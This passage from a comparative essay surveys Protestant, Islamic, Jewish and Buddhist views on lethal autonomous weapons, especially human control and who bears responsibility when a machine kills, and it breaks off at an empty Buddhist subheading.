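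### Germany, Canada and the peace churches

The Evangelical Church in Germany (EKD), a federation of Lutheran, Reformed and United churches, belongs to the WCC but has taken a more conditional position. In its 2025 peace memorandum, *Welt in Unordnung* ("A World in Disorder"), the EKD's council called for a ban on autonomous weapons insofar as humans do not control what they target. It argued that these weapons lack moral judgement, could escalate a conflict, are open to misuse, and separate the human being from the weapon. The council also backed treaties to ban or at least contain them.

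The same paragraph then makes the position provisional. Autonomous weapons could be an advantage in defence, so the council proposed to watch developments closely and keep re-examining its position. The council's first reason was that weapons lack moral judgement, and a military advantage would not change that. If this reason were decisive, as it is for Leo XIV, such an advantage could not reopen the question. The council evidently treats the reason as one weighty consideration among several.

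The council reasons similarly about nuclear weapons. It wrote that ethics requires abolishing them but that possessing them may be politically necessary, and that those responsible incur guilt whichever course they choose. The war in Ukraine explains much of this approach. In 2019 the EKD's synod had demanded a ban on nuclear weapons, but according to *Friedensethik unter neuen Vorzeichen*, Russia's invasion in 2022 forced the church to defend its largely pacifist stance. The memorandum now states that Christian pacifism cannot be justified as a general political theory. Körting (2025), in *Hajo Funke kritisiert EKD für Abschied vom Pazifismus*, took this as a farewell to pacifism.

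The United Church of Canada, which Methodists, Congregationalists and most of the country's Presbyterians formed in 1925, is closer to the WCC. The church's *Mission & Service partner urges banning killer robots* promotes the WCC's 2021 campaign guide, in which the Anglican bishop of Coventry calls the weapons a "unique menace". Promoting a guide is a weaker commitment than a vote by the church's General Council would be.

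For the historic peace churches, the main question is whether Christians may take part in war at all. Quakers told Charles II in 1660 that they rejected all wars and all fighting with outward weapons, for any purpose. The Mennonites' 1995 *Confession of Faith in a Mennonite Perspective* says that disciples of Christ do not prepare for war or take part in it. A Quaker or Mennonite who holds to these texts can support a ban on autonomous weapons as a way to reduce killing, but cannot accept the implication of "meaningful human control" that a killing may be permissible if a person controls it well enough.

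### Just war, civilians and trust in the state

Pacifists have a clear answer, but it applies to every weapon. Just war theory leaves more room for disagreement. In The Washington Stand's *Pope Leo Is Wrong about Just War* (2026), Robert Maginnis, a retired army officer at the conservative Christian lobby group Family Research Council, rejected Leo's word "outdated". He argued that military AI makes the old criteria more necessary. For example, leaders must take more care that war is a last resort when machines speed up decisions. He agreed with the pope that humans must keep decisions about life and death, but he also cited the Pentagon's directive with approval. Evangelicals have therefore used just war principles to support a ban, a requirement that a human pull the trigger, and "oversight or review".

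Much of that disagreement is about facts. If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer bystanders than the soldier it replaces, love of neighbour seems to favour using it. The preface to a doctoral thesis by Wolfgang Engelhardt makes a theological case of this kind, that a fallen world needs weapons and that using them responsibly means harming as few civilians as possible. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, says the real choice is between smart weapons and dumb ones. A pastor who blogs as pastormiles, in *Who Bears the Sword*, found this largely persuasive, provided the fighting stays within just war limits.

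Luckey's choice leaves out the option Walker wants, a smart weapon that waits for a person's approval. The argument about protecting civilians supports autonomy only where removing the person would save lives, perhaps because an operator would panic or because jamming would cut the radio link. Article 10 says that AI "may" protect non-combatants, which expresses a hope about the technology but does not show that removing human approval would help. Pillay predicts that weapons without meaningful human control will significantly increase the risk of civilian casualties, but he offers no figures either.

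The two camps also differ in how much they trust the state. Maginnis and the chaplain both cite Romans 13, where Paul describes the ruler as God's servant who bears the sword against wrongdoers. In keeping with that view, Article 10 leaves the continual review of military AI to "legitimate authorities", and Article 9 accepts AI in policing, intelligence and surveillance. Pillay is warier of the state and says that companies and governments have been especially eager to pursue autonomous weapons and surveillance by authoritarian states. He wants governments to regulate AI together.

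The EKD council describes its attitude to state institutions as "critical solidarity". Casa Comun's *Wenn sie sagen* (2026), a text from an ecumenical network, argues that this solidarity was not critical enough and accuses the council of taking its decision in agreement with the powerful.

Not all evangelicals trust their government's moral instincts, however. In 2023 a US Air Force general said that America's "Judeo-Christian" society has a moral compass that some rivals lack. A columnist replied in Christianity Today's *When AI Goes to War* (2023) that such norms were not enough to keep AI warfare ethical. The WCC does not trust states to supervise their own weapons, but it needs governments to write and obey the treaty it wants.

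### Who carries the blame?

Both camps insist that people remain responsible. Pillay says that machines cannot suffer punishment or reflect on wrongdoing, so accountability must remain with those who make, command, operate or authorise the weapons. The ERLC's signatories deny that humans "can or should" cede moral responsibility to any AI people ever create.

Protestant bodies differ on whether autonomous weapons can create a responsibility gap, in which no person is answerable for a wrongful killing. The signatories hold that humans cannot cede responsibility, which implies that someone is always answerable. Pillay fears that a gap could arise in practice unless states draw clear lines of responsibility. At a 2024 meeting in Geneva, Kolade Fadahunsi, a minister of the Methodist Church in Nigeria, described the problem in terms of sin, asking "who is responsible to carry this sin?" if a machine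 kills without human control.

Sparrow's example of the learning weapon that kills surrendering soldiers is difficult for both camps. The signatories would have to say which person is guilty, although nobody ordered or foresaw the killing. Pillay lists those who might be responsible, from programmers to governments, but gives no rule for choosing among them. The EKD council expects that uncertainty about who was responsible will also complicate questions of guilt and efforts at reconciliation after the war.

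## How does Islamic law judge autonomous weapons?

Islamic jurists have long had rules for arrows that go astray, traps that kill a passer-by and enemies who shelter behind prisoners. Several scholars have applied these rules to autonomous weapons. They agree that a machine cannot be responsible for a killing but disagree about what follows from this, including whether a Muslim state may build such a weapon. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's general ruling on AI does not mention weapons.

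### What the official texts leave open

In Resolution 258, adopted in May 2025, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy ruled that developing and using AI is permissible by default, under six conditions. Its purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful. AI must bring benefit and prevent harm, and it must not insult religions. It must protect information, rights and freedoms, and it must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation. Its use must be honest, transparent and properly documented.

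Two of these conditions could apply to weapons. The first condition forbids an attack by an autonomous weapon if the Islamic law of war does, but the academy did not say whether that law forbids one. The condition about security is harder to apply, because a weapon is meant to threaten somebody's security and may protect somebody else's.

The academy's parent body, the Organization of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), had raised the subject before the academy ruled. In its *Jeddah Declaration on the Guiding Principles of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), the OIC's human rights commission (OIC-IPHRC) warned that AI could help develop lethal autonomous weapons "to be used indiscriminately to target the civilians". It also urged the academy to study the questions AI raises in Islamic law. That November, the Organization of Islamic Cooperation (2024) expressed "deep concern" about the weapons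 to the CCW's members, but this was a diplomatic position, not a religious ruling. The academy may have wanted to settle general principles first, since it also recommended more symposiums on AI.

Before ruling, the academy reviewed the Riyadh Charter, a statement of AI ethics by the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO). ICESCO and Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, SDAIA, launched the charter in September 2024, and 53 states approved it in March 2025, according to the abstract of its republication, *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (ICESCO and SDAIA, 2026). ICESCO's director-general also chaired the committee that drafted the decisions of the academy's AI session (ICESCO, 2025).

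ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024) summarizes the charter's principles, which include human control over AI systems, accountability for their effects, and compensation for harm. Applied to war, these principles would count against a weapon that attacks by itself. But ICESCO describes the charter as a guide for education, science and culture, and the summary does not mention lethal force. In December, ICESCO (2025) announced an agreement with SDAIA to put the charter into practice across ICESCO's member states.

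### May a state build a weapon it may not use?

*Autonomous Weapons without Responsibility* (2026), by Taj Muhammad and Zia Ullah Rahmani, treats making a weapon and using it as separate questions. Muhammad teaches law at Bahria University in Islamabad, and Rahmani advises the Red Cross on Islamic law in Pakistan.

On making weapons, Muhammad and Rahmani begin with verse 8:60 of the Qur'an, which commands Muslims to prepare "whatever you are able of power" to frighten their enemies. The Prophet explained "power" as shooting, which in his time meant archery. Most commentators take archery as an example and apply the verse to the effective weapons of every age. Mufti Muhammad Shafi, a twentieth-century Pakistani scholar, included bombs, tanks and submarines. A minority think the Arabic wording requires only some of these weapons, enough to deter an attack. Muhammad and Rahmani conclude that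 once autonomous weapons are common, some scholars would consider it a collective duty to make them, one that some Muslims can perform on behalf of all.

The verse aims to frighten an enemy, which explains why there is a duty to build a weapon that one may not use to attack. The Egyptian jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi likewise thought Muslims should make weapons of mass destruction but never use them. However, such weapons deter an enemy only if the enemy suspects that their owners will break their own law.

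Muhammad and Rahmani also want the United Nations and the Red Cross to persuade every country that could build autonomous weapons not to. This is consistent with a duty to build them, because the duty would arise only after the weapons had spread, and an effective treaty would prevent that.

Mufti Ghulam Majid's *Manufacturing of fully autonomous weapons and their use in the war* (2025) forbids building them as well. Majid is a senior research officer at Pakistan's Council of Islamic Ideology, which advises parliament on whether laws conform to Islam, but his article is not a council ruling. He accepts the majority reading of the verse but asks why, if "power" means the strongest weapons of the age, the Prophet named archery when he had a catapult set up against the fortress of Ta'if.

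Majid answers that jurists allow the catapult only in particular circumstances, so weapons of that kind are a secondary part of the duty. He excludes weapons that are unlawful in every war, and he counts autonomous weapons among them because he thinks they erase the distinction between fighters and everyone else.

Majid's ban on building autonomous weapons therefore depends on their having no lawful use. Muhammad and Rahmani think such weapons can lawfully be used in defence. If they are right, an autonomous weapon that shoots down incoming missiles resembles the catapult, and Majid's reasoning gives no ground to forbid building it.

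Majid relies mainly on jurists of the Hanafi school, one of the four Sunni schools of law, whose authority would not settle the matter for Shia Muslims. There is a Shia precedent for forbidding a weapon's manufacture as well as its use. In 2005 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that Ali Khamenei, then its supreme leader, had issued a fatwa against producing, stockpiling or using nuclear weapons. A Shia jurist could extend that reasoning to autonomous weapons, but would first have to decide whether they are as indiscriminate as a nuclear bomb. Majid also cites an Arabic study by Qasim al-Falih that compares Islamic and international law on high-technology weapons.

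### Four grounds against using them to attack

Muhammad and Rahmani's first argument is that Islam, like international law, requires distinction and proportionality. The Qur'an tells Muslims to fight "those who fight you" (2:190), and they infer that nobody else is a lawful target. They doubt that a machine can tell whether a fighter lying on the ground is wounded, and so protected, or only pretending. A machine must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against a military advantage that may change from minute to minute.

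Better machines would weaken these claims. The two scholars cite a 2012 Human Rights Watch report for several of them, and that report is a poor guide to the machines of 2026.

Their second ground is the duty to keep agreements. Muslims are party to the Geneva Conventions, so they would have a religious duty to follow these principles even if Islamic law did not contain them. But this duty adds no new limit on weapons. Muhammad and Rahmani mention two military lawyers, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who found that no rule of international humanitarian law bans autonomous weapons as such. The argument would matter more if states agreed on a ban, because a Muslim state that joined would then have a religious duty as well as a legal one to obey it.

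The other two grounds come from Islamic law alone. One is ahliyyah, the legal capacity that an actor needs for an act to count as theirs. It includes reason, will and accountability. Retaliation, blood money (compensation for the victim's family) and sin all require an actor to whom the killing can be attributed. An autonomous weapon lacks this capacity, so Muhammad and Rahmani see a responsibility gap. They consider the gap unlawful in itself, since Islamic law requires whoever takes military action to be known and accountable.

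The last ground is that a machine can neither worship nor intend to draw nearer to God. A justified war is jihad, and fighting in it is an act of worship that requires a sane, adult Muslim with that intention.

### The arrow, the horse and the hunting dog

As they stand, the arguments from capacity and worship would also rule out the bow. An arrow has no reason or will and cannot be a Muslim. Yet nobody thinks this spoils the archer's worship, because the archer has the intention and the arrow is only a tool. Muhammad and Rahmani themselves cite a saying of the Prophet that God will admit three people to Paradise for a single arrow: its maker, its supplier and the one who shoots it. By the same reasoning, several people could presumably share the blame for launching an autonomous weapon.

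The two scholars do distinguish autonomous weapons from bullets and rolling boulders, because a bullet makes no decisions. This distinction helps define the weapons, but the scholars still need to explain why a machine's decision would break the link between the user and the result.

An animal is a harder case for them because it does make choices. A warhorse may bolt and trample a bystander. *Autonomous Warfare and Moral Dilemmas* (Saputra and Daipon, 2026) notes that classical jurists held the owner or handler liable when an animal did harm. The Qur'an also permits Muslims to eat game caught by trained hunting animals if they mention God's name over it (5:4), which jurists usually expect the hunter to do when releasing the animal. The hunter's intention still covers a kill that the dog makes out of his sight. Killing the wrong person is far worse than killing the wrong hare, so a jurist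 could demand closer control in war. But that argument would be about risk and would have little to do with the machine's lack of a soul.

Majid considers an argument for autonomous weapons based on chapter 105 of the Qur'an, in which flocks of birds destroy the army of Abraha, a ruler who marched on Mecca with elephants, by pelting it with stones of baked clay. Someone might argue that this attack took place without human intervention and is therefore a precedent for killer robots. Majid gives no reply, but an obvious one is that God sends the birds in the story and, unlike a defence ministry, needs neither a lawful commander nor a way to check the targets.

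AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) offer a useful test for what would break the link between a weapon and its user. In *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation, they ask whether an AI system is a mere tool or needs new legal treatment. They would have jurists look at how autonomous and predictable the system is, whether learning changes its behaviour, and whether it might do things its programmer neither intended nor could foresee.

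An arrow has none of these features. A trained horse has some autonomy, but its rider knows its habits. The user of a Harpy drone knows that it will attack an enemy radar. A weapon that identifies suspected fighters by their behaviour, and keeps learning while in use, could have all of these features. The argument from ahliyyah is strong against the learning weapon, because its user may be unable to say in advance whom it will kill or why. The argument is much weaker against the Harpy, and the risk to civilians near the radar should be judged under the rules of distinction and proportionality.

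### Who pays, who fasts and who is guilty?

Majid also argues from liability, using rules set out by the eighth-century jurist al-Shaybani and his commentator al-Sarakhsi. If an archer's bowstring snaps and the arrow hits a Muslim in his own ranks, his kin group owes blood money and the archer himself owes an expiation, which today means fasting for two consecutive months. If a soldier knowingly kills a Muslim whom the enemy has forced to march with them, he owes blood money from his own property. If he shoots a Muslim he takes for an enemy, the law treats the killing as a mistake, and he owes blood money. The precedent is the death of al-Yaman, a Muslim whom other Muslims killed by mistake. The Prophet required compensation for his death.

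Majid's first case suggests that Islamic law could be applied to an autonomous weapon by charging whoever launched it. He points out that a robot has no kin or property and cannot fast, but the same is true of an arrow, and the jurists charged the archer.

The other two cases help him more because their outcomes depend on what the attacker knew or believed about the victim. But when an autonomous weapon mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the commander may never have had any belief about the farmer. The killing then looks less like al-Yaman's death and more like a death in a trap. Saputra and Daipon hold the person who set the trap liable, and they likewise hold anyone who could have foreseen harm from an AI system liable for it. A developer who knew that a system might misclassify civilians and added no safeguards could be guilty of negligence.

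Saputra and Daipon, who work at an Islamic university in Indonesia, argue that because the machine lacks capacity, responsibility always falls on people, including engineers, planners and political leaders. Muhammad and Rahmani conclude instead that this lack of capacity leaves nobody responsible and so makes the attack unlawful. Saputra and Daipon recommend "caution rather than condemnation" and would allow AI as a tool under tight human control. Some of their references are careless, such as an engineering paper on detecting pedestrians, which they cite for the claim that a machine can never bear moral responsibility. But the comparison with a trap is apt and does not depend on those references.

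It does not fully close the gap, however. If liability requires that someone could have foreseen the harm, Sparrow's case of the learning weapon is still unsolved. Perhaps nobody would bear the guilt, but Islamic law could still compensate the victims' families, since classical jurists awarded blood money even when the killer was a child or insane.

The Fiqh Academy has recommended a study of whether AI could have legal personality. That status might let a machine own funds to pay blood money, but the machine still could not fast or repent.

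### Human shields

Majid relies on intention most when he discusses tatarrus, the classical problem of an enemy who uses Muslims, sometimes children, as shields. The Hanafi jurists he cites allow the army to shoot. If an arrow hits a child, the archer has not sinned, because he aimed at the enemy. Majid says an attack that will also kill noncombatants is generally allowed only if victory is impossible without it and the attackers intend to kill only the fighters. He argues that a robot can never meet the second condition, because only a human can intend to kill one group and not the other.

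But an archer forms his intention before he shoots, and a commander can do the same before launching a weapon. If a commander knows that the enemy holds prisoners in a fort and sends an autonomous weapon against the gunmen on its walls, his intention seems as good as the archer's.

Majid's argument is stronger when the weapon encounters human shields that nobody expected. Someone must then judge whether victory depends on shooting at that moment, and the commander, who does not know the children are there, has not made that judgment. This problem concerns necessity more than intention. It is serious because al-Qaeda's writers have stretched the doctrine of tatarrus (human shields) to excuse bombings that killed Muslim bystanders.

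Designers could make the weapon hold fire whenever it detects a child near its target. The weapon would then never rely on the classical permission, so this objection of Majid's would not apply. Militarily, the drawback is that an enemy might learn to keep children close.

### The exception for defence

Muhammad and Rahmani permit autonomous weapons that only protect civilians, soldiers, and civilian or military installations. They introduce this exception in their discussion of international law and do not derive it from Islamic sources. The exception is weak because their reasons against attack also apply to defence. A sentry gun outside a base must still distinguish an attacker from a civilian, it has no more legal capacity than a weapon used to attack, and defending Muslims is also jihad.

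One way to defend the exception is to narrow it to interceptors that destroy only unmanned objects, since there is then no killing to attribute to anyone. Such interceptors also seem compatible with Leo XIV's argument. This narrower exception fits the two scholars' reasons well, but their wording is broader and seems to allow the sentry gun.

Another way is to appeal to necessity, which in Islamic law can excuse what is normally forbidden. Saputra and Daipon mention it for states facing an existential threat, and add that such exceptions must still minimise harm and protect life. Necessity could excuse the sentry gun, but a state fighting for its survival could also invoke it for an attack on the enemy's airfields. Muhammad and Rahmani would need another reason to forbid that attack.

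## Does Jewish law allow a machine to decide to kill?

Rabbis disagree, and few of them have issued a formal ruling. Rabbi Daniel Nevins wrote the fullest one, a responsum that the Conservative movement's law committee approved unanimously in 2019. He answered no, writing that only humans have "the right and the responsibility to make life and death decisions", and that they must authorise lethal actions in transport, medicine and war. In a November 2018 column, *And you shall be like God, knowing good and evil*, Rabbi Michael Abraham argued that much of the resistance to autonomous weapons is fear of technology, and that a machine may decide better than a person. Both rabbis hold people responsible for what their machines do, but they disagree about whether that responsibility is enough to allow a machine to decide to kill.

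### Who is liable when an agent cannot refuse?

Nevins begins with the law of agency, because a machine that acts for somebody resembles an agent. In the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate, an agent normally counts as the person who sent him, so a man can betroth a woman through an agent. Wrongdoing is an exception. If a man sends a friend to steal a neighbour's ox, the friend is liable. He cannot plead that he was following orders, because he should have obeyed God. The man who sent him is still morally at fault.

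Two rabbis in the Talmud limited this exception by discussing a courtyard. Under rabbinic property law, a courtyard can act for its owner by acquiring an ownerless object that lands in it. But the object may turn out to belong to somebody else. Ravina said that an agent takes the blame for a wrong only if the law binds the agent, and no law binds a courtyard. Rav Sama said that an agent takes the blame only if it could have refused, and a courtyard cannot refuse what people put in it. On either view, the courtyard's owner is liable.

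Nevins compares today's machines to the courtyard. Neither has legal obligations or free will, so liability stays with the person who sent the machine. He thinks it would be as absurd to punish a car for murdering a pedestrian as to punish a courtyard for stealing a goat. The Pakistani scholars Muhammad and Rahmani also started from a machine's lack of legal capacity, but they concluded that nobody answers for its killings.

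However, a courtyard usually has one owner, while many people are involved in producing and using a weapon. Nevins asks whether the sender is the designer, the manufacturer, the seller or the user. He would hold liable whoever is most responsible for the particular action, and suggests that several people could share the liability. The Jerusalem Post considers the commander, the developer and the state, and finds problems with each. A commander should not be blamed for an error he could not have anticipated. A developer may have finished work long before the weapon is used, since Israel's Arrow missile-defence system was first used operationally 35 years after work on it began.

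Jewish law also reduces liability when the harm is indirect. An archer is fully liable for the damage his arrow does, but someone who starts a normally safe fire is not fully liable for what burns if an unusual wind spreads it. Nevins quotes Rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein, an Orthodox scholar who died in 2015. Lichtenstein feared that technology would let people cause severe damage so indirectly that the law could not hold them liable, and he called on leading rabbis to deal with the problem. Jewish law can therefore leave a responsibility gap too. Nevins would prevent this gap for weapons by requiring a person to authorise each lethal attack.

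### The law of the pursuer

The rules on agency determine who is liable for a killing, but not whether the killing was permitted. For that, Nevins applies the law of the pursuer (*rodef*), a person who is trying to kill someone. The Talmud teaches that "if one comes to kill you, rise up quickly to kill him", and the defender does not have to give a warning first.

The defender must still use the least lethal means that will work. Maimonides, who codified Jewish law in the twelfth century, wrote that anyone who kills a pursuer he could have stopped by injuring a limb has shed blood and deserves to die, though no court may execute the killer. Nevins's biblical model is David, who spared his pursuer, King Saul, when he could have killed him.

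This is stricter than the ordinary law of war, which generally lets a soldier kill an enemy fighter even when wounding him would be enough. Nevins doubts that even a weapon that can tell fighters from civilians and uses proportionate force would satisfy Jewish law.

However, the rule about minimum force does not by itself exclude machines. A robot has no life to lose, so it could wait longer than a frightened soldier before firing, or aim at a truck's tyres. Nevins reports the roboticist Ronald Arkin's view that autonomous weapons could restrain soldiers' baser instincts, and he credits a colleague with the idea that using machines might be "arguably mandatory" if they behaved more consistently than people.

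Nevins replies that moral agency requires a body, a sense of one's own mortality, and the capacity for responsibility and guilt, all of which machines lack. He also points out that Jewish law is extremely cautious about the evidence needed to justify killing. For executions, the rabbis set standards of proof that courts could hardly ever meet.

The law of the pursuer is hard to apply to war because a pursuer is attacking somebody now, while armies also kill soldiers who are asleep or driving a supply truck. Rabbis usually justify such killing under separate rules about which wars a nation may fight. Nevins does not explain how much of the law of the pursuer applies in war, so a general could accept the duty to use minimum force in a street attack but deny that it applies in battle.

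### Missiles, radars and too little time

Nevins accepts autonomous defences that attack objects such as missiles or malicious software. Nobody has to judge a human life when an interceptor hits an unmanned rocket. He also counts mines and sensors as inanimate targets. That wording would seem to allow the Harpy drone, which attacks radars, but a radar may have a crew. His reasons suggest that the ban should apply whenever people are likely to be in or beside the target, and somebody would have to check that before launching the weapon.

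Elsewhere in the responsum, Nevins wants humans consulted in every life-or-death situation "unless the delay required for such consultation will imperil human life". It is safer to read this exception as applying to driverless cars, and perhaps hospitals, but not to weapons. The sentence closes his discussion of cars. When he turns to weapons in the next paragraphs, he makes no such exception, and he suggests keeping operators on duty around the clock to authorise lethal attacks. If the exception did cover weapons, an army could use it to excuse almost any automatic fire in defence.

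That reading creates a problem for the final ruling, in which Nevins requires human authorisation in both transport and war. There is no time to consult anyone when a car is about to crash, so for cars he must mean that people approve the rules in advance. A commander could then ask why advance approval is not enough for a weapon. Nevins could answer that a car's designers want it to hit nobody, while an anti-personnel weapon has to select a victim.

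He admits that keeping a human in the loop will put an army at a disadvantage. In a later lecture, which The Jewish Chronicle reported, he said that armies learned to jam the link between drones and their pilots, and that drones with their own maps and targeting information then replaced the piloted ones. He asked what such a drone would do if an armoured troop carrier had moved from an empty field into a town and was now surrounded by children. Nevins's rule would ground the drone once the link failed, even if the carrier had stayed in the field.

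### The soldier who says no

In the Talmud, a sender is liable for the act of an agent who cannot refuse. Nadav Berman, a scholar of Jewish thought and former Israeli tank commander, argues in *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that a machine's inability to refuse can also be a reason not to send it at all. He also argues from the image of God and from personal responsibility. Berman is not a pacifist, and he did not present his article as a legal ruling.

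Berman draws his argument about refusal from the first book of Samuel, where King Saul orders his guards to kill the priests of Nob and they refuse. Berman says that a soldier must be able to refuse an immoral order to count as an ethical agent, whereas armies want machines that obey. He doubts that programmers would, or even could, give a machine a real ability to refuse.

AI systems now decline some requests, but a government that bought a weapon could insist that its makers remove any such limit. The story also shows that human refusal is not a reliable safeguard, because Saul finds another man, Doeg the Edomite, to kill the priests. Still, Saul had to find someone willing, which a ruler with an army of machines would not need to do. Berman therefore worries about democracy as well as war, and expects that a state that accepts robot soldiers will find it hard to reject robot police. He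 proposes that at least two soldiers be present whenever the army uses an armed drone to attack, which echoes the biblical rule that a death sentence needs two witnesses.

Berman illustrates personal responsibility with the story of King David, who arranges for Uriah to die in battle so that he can marry Uriah's wife. David's orders pass through his general, and enemy soldiers do the killing, yet the prophet Nathan holds David guilty. The story supports blaming people who kill through a chain of agents, but it doesn't rule out using a machine to kill, since a commander can accept the blame for what his machine does.

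The argument from the image of God relies on Genesis 9:6, which the evangelical ethicist Andrew Walker also cited. The verse says that whoever sheds human blood, "by man shall his blood be shed". Berman infers that even a murderer must die at human hands. But the verse alone cannot settle the question of weapons, because the Hebrew for "by man" can also mean "within man", and rabbis have drawn quite different laws from it. Nevins mentions a Talmudic rabbi who read it as banning abortion for non-Jews. Around 1700, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi used it to argue that destroying a golem, an artificial man, is not murder, because a golem has not grown inside a human being.

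Berman also argues that if Jewish law requires a human to slaughter an animal for kosher meat, it must care at least as much about who kills a person. The comparison is weak because the rules of kosher slaughter determine whether Jews may eat the meat, not whether killing the animal by machine wrongs it.

Berman exempts fixed defensive weapons, such as surface-to-air missiles and land mines, from his argument, and says that self-defence permits and even requires them. His reasons fit the missiles well if they shoot down rockets, but they don't fit land mines, because a mine kills whoever steps on it and cannot refuse to kill or recognise anyone as made in the image of God.

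### Abraham's case for the machine

Abraham, an Israeli Orthodox rabbi who trained as a physicist, begins with self-driving cars. Critics say that nobody can program a car for every emergency. He replies that this objection applies to older software, which follows a fixed list of instructions, while newer systems learn from examples, much as people do. Critics also worry about malfunctions, bad choices and whose values the car will follow. Abraham answers that human drivers get tired, act on impulse and hold differing values, and that nobody checks their ethics before giving them a licence.

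He makes the same comparison for weapons. Soldiers also mistake civilians for fighters, states with very different values already own conventional weapons, and nuclear bombs do far more damage than autonomous weapons. The line between autonomous and conventional weapons is also blurred, since a modern missile makes some decisions in flight. He doubts that a treaty would help, because democracies would obey it while dictators and terrorists kept building the weapons.

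Abraham concludes that people fear being in the power of something that is not human more than they fear the results, and that they would rather suffer under a familiar human tyrant. He says he feels this fear too but can find little rational basis for it. He may be right about many people's motives, but their objections could still be sound.

Abraham also responds to opponents of these weapons. Some say that a machine must never decide to kill, even if letting it do so would save lives. He asks why the machine's decisions do not count as those of the people who built it and sent it out. Others fear that nobody could be put on trial. He says that the designers and users can answer for the weapon, and that even if they could not, saving lives might matter more than having someone to prosecute.

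Nevins demands human approval for each attack, but his comparison with the courtyard already attributes the machine's act to its sender. If the sender has killed, a human has made the decision, and Nevins needs a further reason for his demand. The law of the pursuer can supply one, though he does not use it this way. It allows a defender to kill only if nothing less will stop the attacker, and a commander who does not know whom the weapon will meet cannot have judged that. Abraham could reply that a machine would assess this more accurately. The dispute is then whether an accurate result is enough or a person must have made the judgement.

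Abraham estimates that learning systems will be more careful than people, but he offers no evidence about how autonomous weapons perform. Learning also weakens his argument, since a system that keeps learning is harder for its commander to predict. He does accept some regulation of these weapons, as he would for any others.

At the end of the column, Abraham describes his son's proposal for stopping rocket fire from Gaza. A website would name the next five houses to be destroyed, their residents would get a warning, and bombs would hit the houses automatically after the next launch. The argument was that whoever fired the rocket would be responsible for destroying the houses, since no Israeli would make the decision. Abraham said that at first glance he was in favour, subject to legal and other questions, but he rejected the claim about responsibility because he sees no difference between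 building a system that pulls the trigger and pulling it oneself.

He also quoted the Nobel laureate Robert Aumann, who was working on a similar system. Aumann wanted no human control over it because critics would otherwise call Israelis criminals and murderers. Both schemes use the machine partly to deflect blame, which is close to what Lichtenstein feared. Destroying the homes of people who had fired nothing would also be collective punishment, which the Geneva Conventions forbid whether a person or a machine releases the bombs.

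### Is dignity outweighed?

Unlike Abraham, Mois Navon sees something specially wrong with a machine that kills, but he would still allow it. Navon is an ordained rabbi and a founding engineer of Mobileye, which makes chips for self-driving cars, according to Divrei Navon's *About Mois Navon*. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems for Policing* (2025), published in the journal Theology and Science, he grants that a machine cannot recognise a person's worth, so letting it kill treats people as objects and violates their dignity. But he argues from Jewish legal sources that preserving life and social harmony take precedence over dignity, so concern for dignity need not stop armies or police from using such weapons.

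Navon's conclusion depends on the weapons preserving life. He also answers only the objection based on dignity, and leaves open who is liable when the machine shoots the wrong person. Policing is a difficult case for his view because the duty to use minimum force applies so strongly there. Officers can often surround a suspect and wait, and the suspect has a right to a trial.

Rabbi Shlomo Brody, an Orthodox writer on military ethics, also treats dignity as one value among several in *Jewish Ethics in the Age of Autonomous Warfare* (2023). He lists nine values that bear on war, including individual responsibility, courage and a nation's special duty to its own people. He argues that a person must decide because none of these values always comes first.

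Brody's example is from September 2003, when the leaders of Hamas met in a three-storey building in Gaza. Avi Dichter, the head of Israel's security service, thought that a bomb big enough to destroy the building would be proportionate. Moshe Yaalon, the military chief of staff, feared dozens of civilian deaths and persuaded the prime minister to call off the bombing. The air force fired a smaller missile at the third floor, but the meeting was on the first, and the leaders escaped. Brody thinks both sides had sound arguments. He stresses that Yaalon and Dichter could each explain which values they had put first, defend the choice and learn from it. He argues that a machine could not give such a moral account, even if its decisions were as good as theirs.

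Brody thinks the problem of legal liability can be solved, for example by agreeing that the last human to make a decision is responsible. He welcomes AI that identifies targets or estimates civilian casualties. He may also accept driverless cars, because a driver in a sudden emergency reacts by reflex and hardly deliberates. So does a soldier at a checkpoint when a car speeds towards him. Brody's argument is therefore convincing for planned strikes like the one in 2003, but it gives much less reason to keep a human in the loop when there is no time to think.

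### How far have Orthodox and military rabbis ruled?

Abraham, Brody and Navon wrote as individuals rather than issuing rulings for a rabbinical body. Berman surveyed the field in 2020 and found that Orthodox authorities had said almost nothing about autonomous weapons. The only treatment in Jewish law he knew of was Nevins's responsum, though he also mentioned Abraham's column as an endorsement of the weapons. He warned against taking the silence as permission.

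Berman also looked at the law books of two chief rabbis of the Israeli army, Avichai Rontzki and Eyal Karim, the latter of whom held the post at the time. The books deal mainly with how religious soldiers can keep the Sabbath, the dietary laws and the times of prayer, and contain little about the ethics of how the army fights. This may be partly because the books are old, as Berman knew of no such work by either man after 2006. His survey is six years old and predates the war in Gaza that began in 2023, so it cannot show whether the military rabbinate has ruled on the subject since.

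It is also unclear whether the Conservative committee has returned to the subject. Nevins has kept to his position. In the lecture that The Jewish Chronicle reported, he said that whenever a life is at stake "a human needs to be in the mix", because people feel responsible and others can hold them responsible for their errors. This wording is looser than that of his responsum, in which he required a human to authorise the attack.

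## Who is responsible for a machine's killing in Buddhist ethics?

Buddhists judge a killing mainly by the intention behind it. A machine has no intentions, so responsibility stays with people. Old rules about traps and orders from Theravāda, the main form of Buddhism in Sri Lanka, Thailand and Myanmar, suggest which people are responsible. They extend to an officer whose weapon kills someone she never saw. But monks wrote these rules for other monks, and no monastic authority seems to have applied them to autonomous weapons. Official Buddhist bodies have said little about such weapons, and the fullest statement comes from a lay movement.

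### The five conditions of killing

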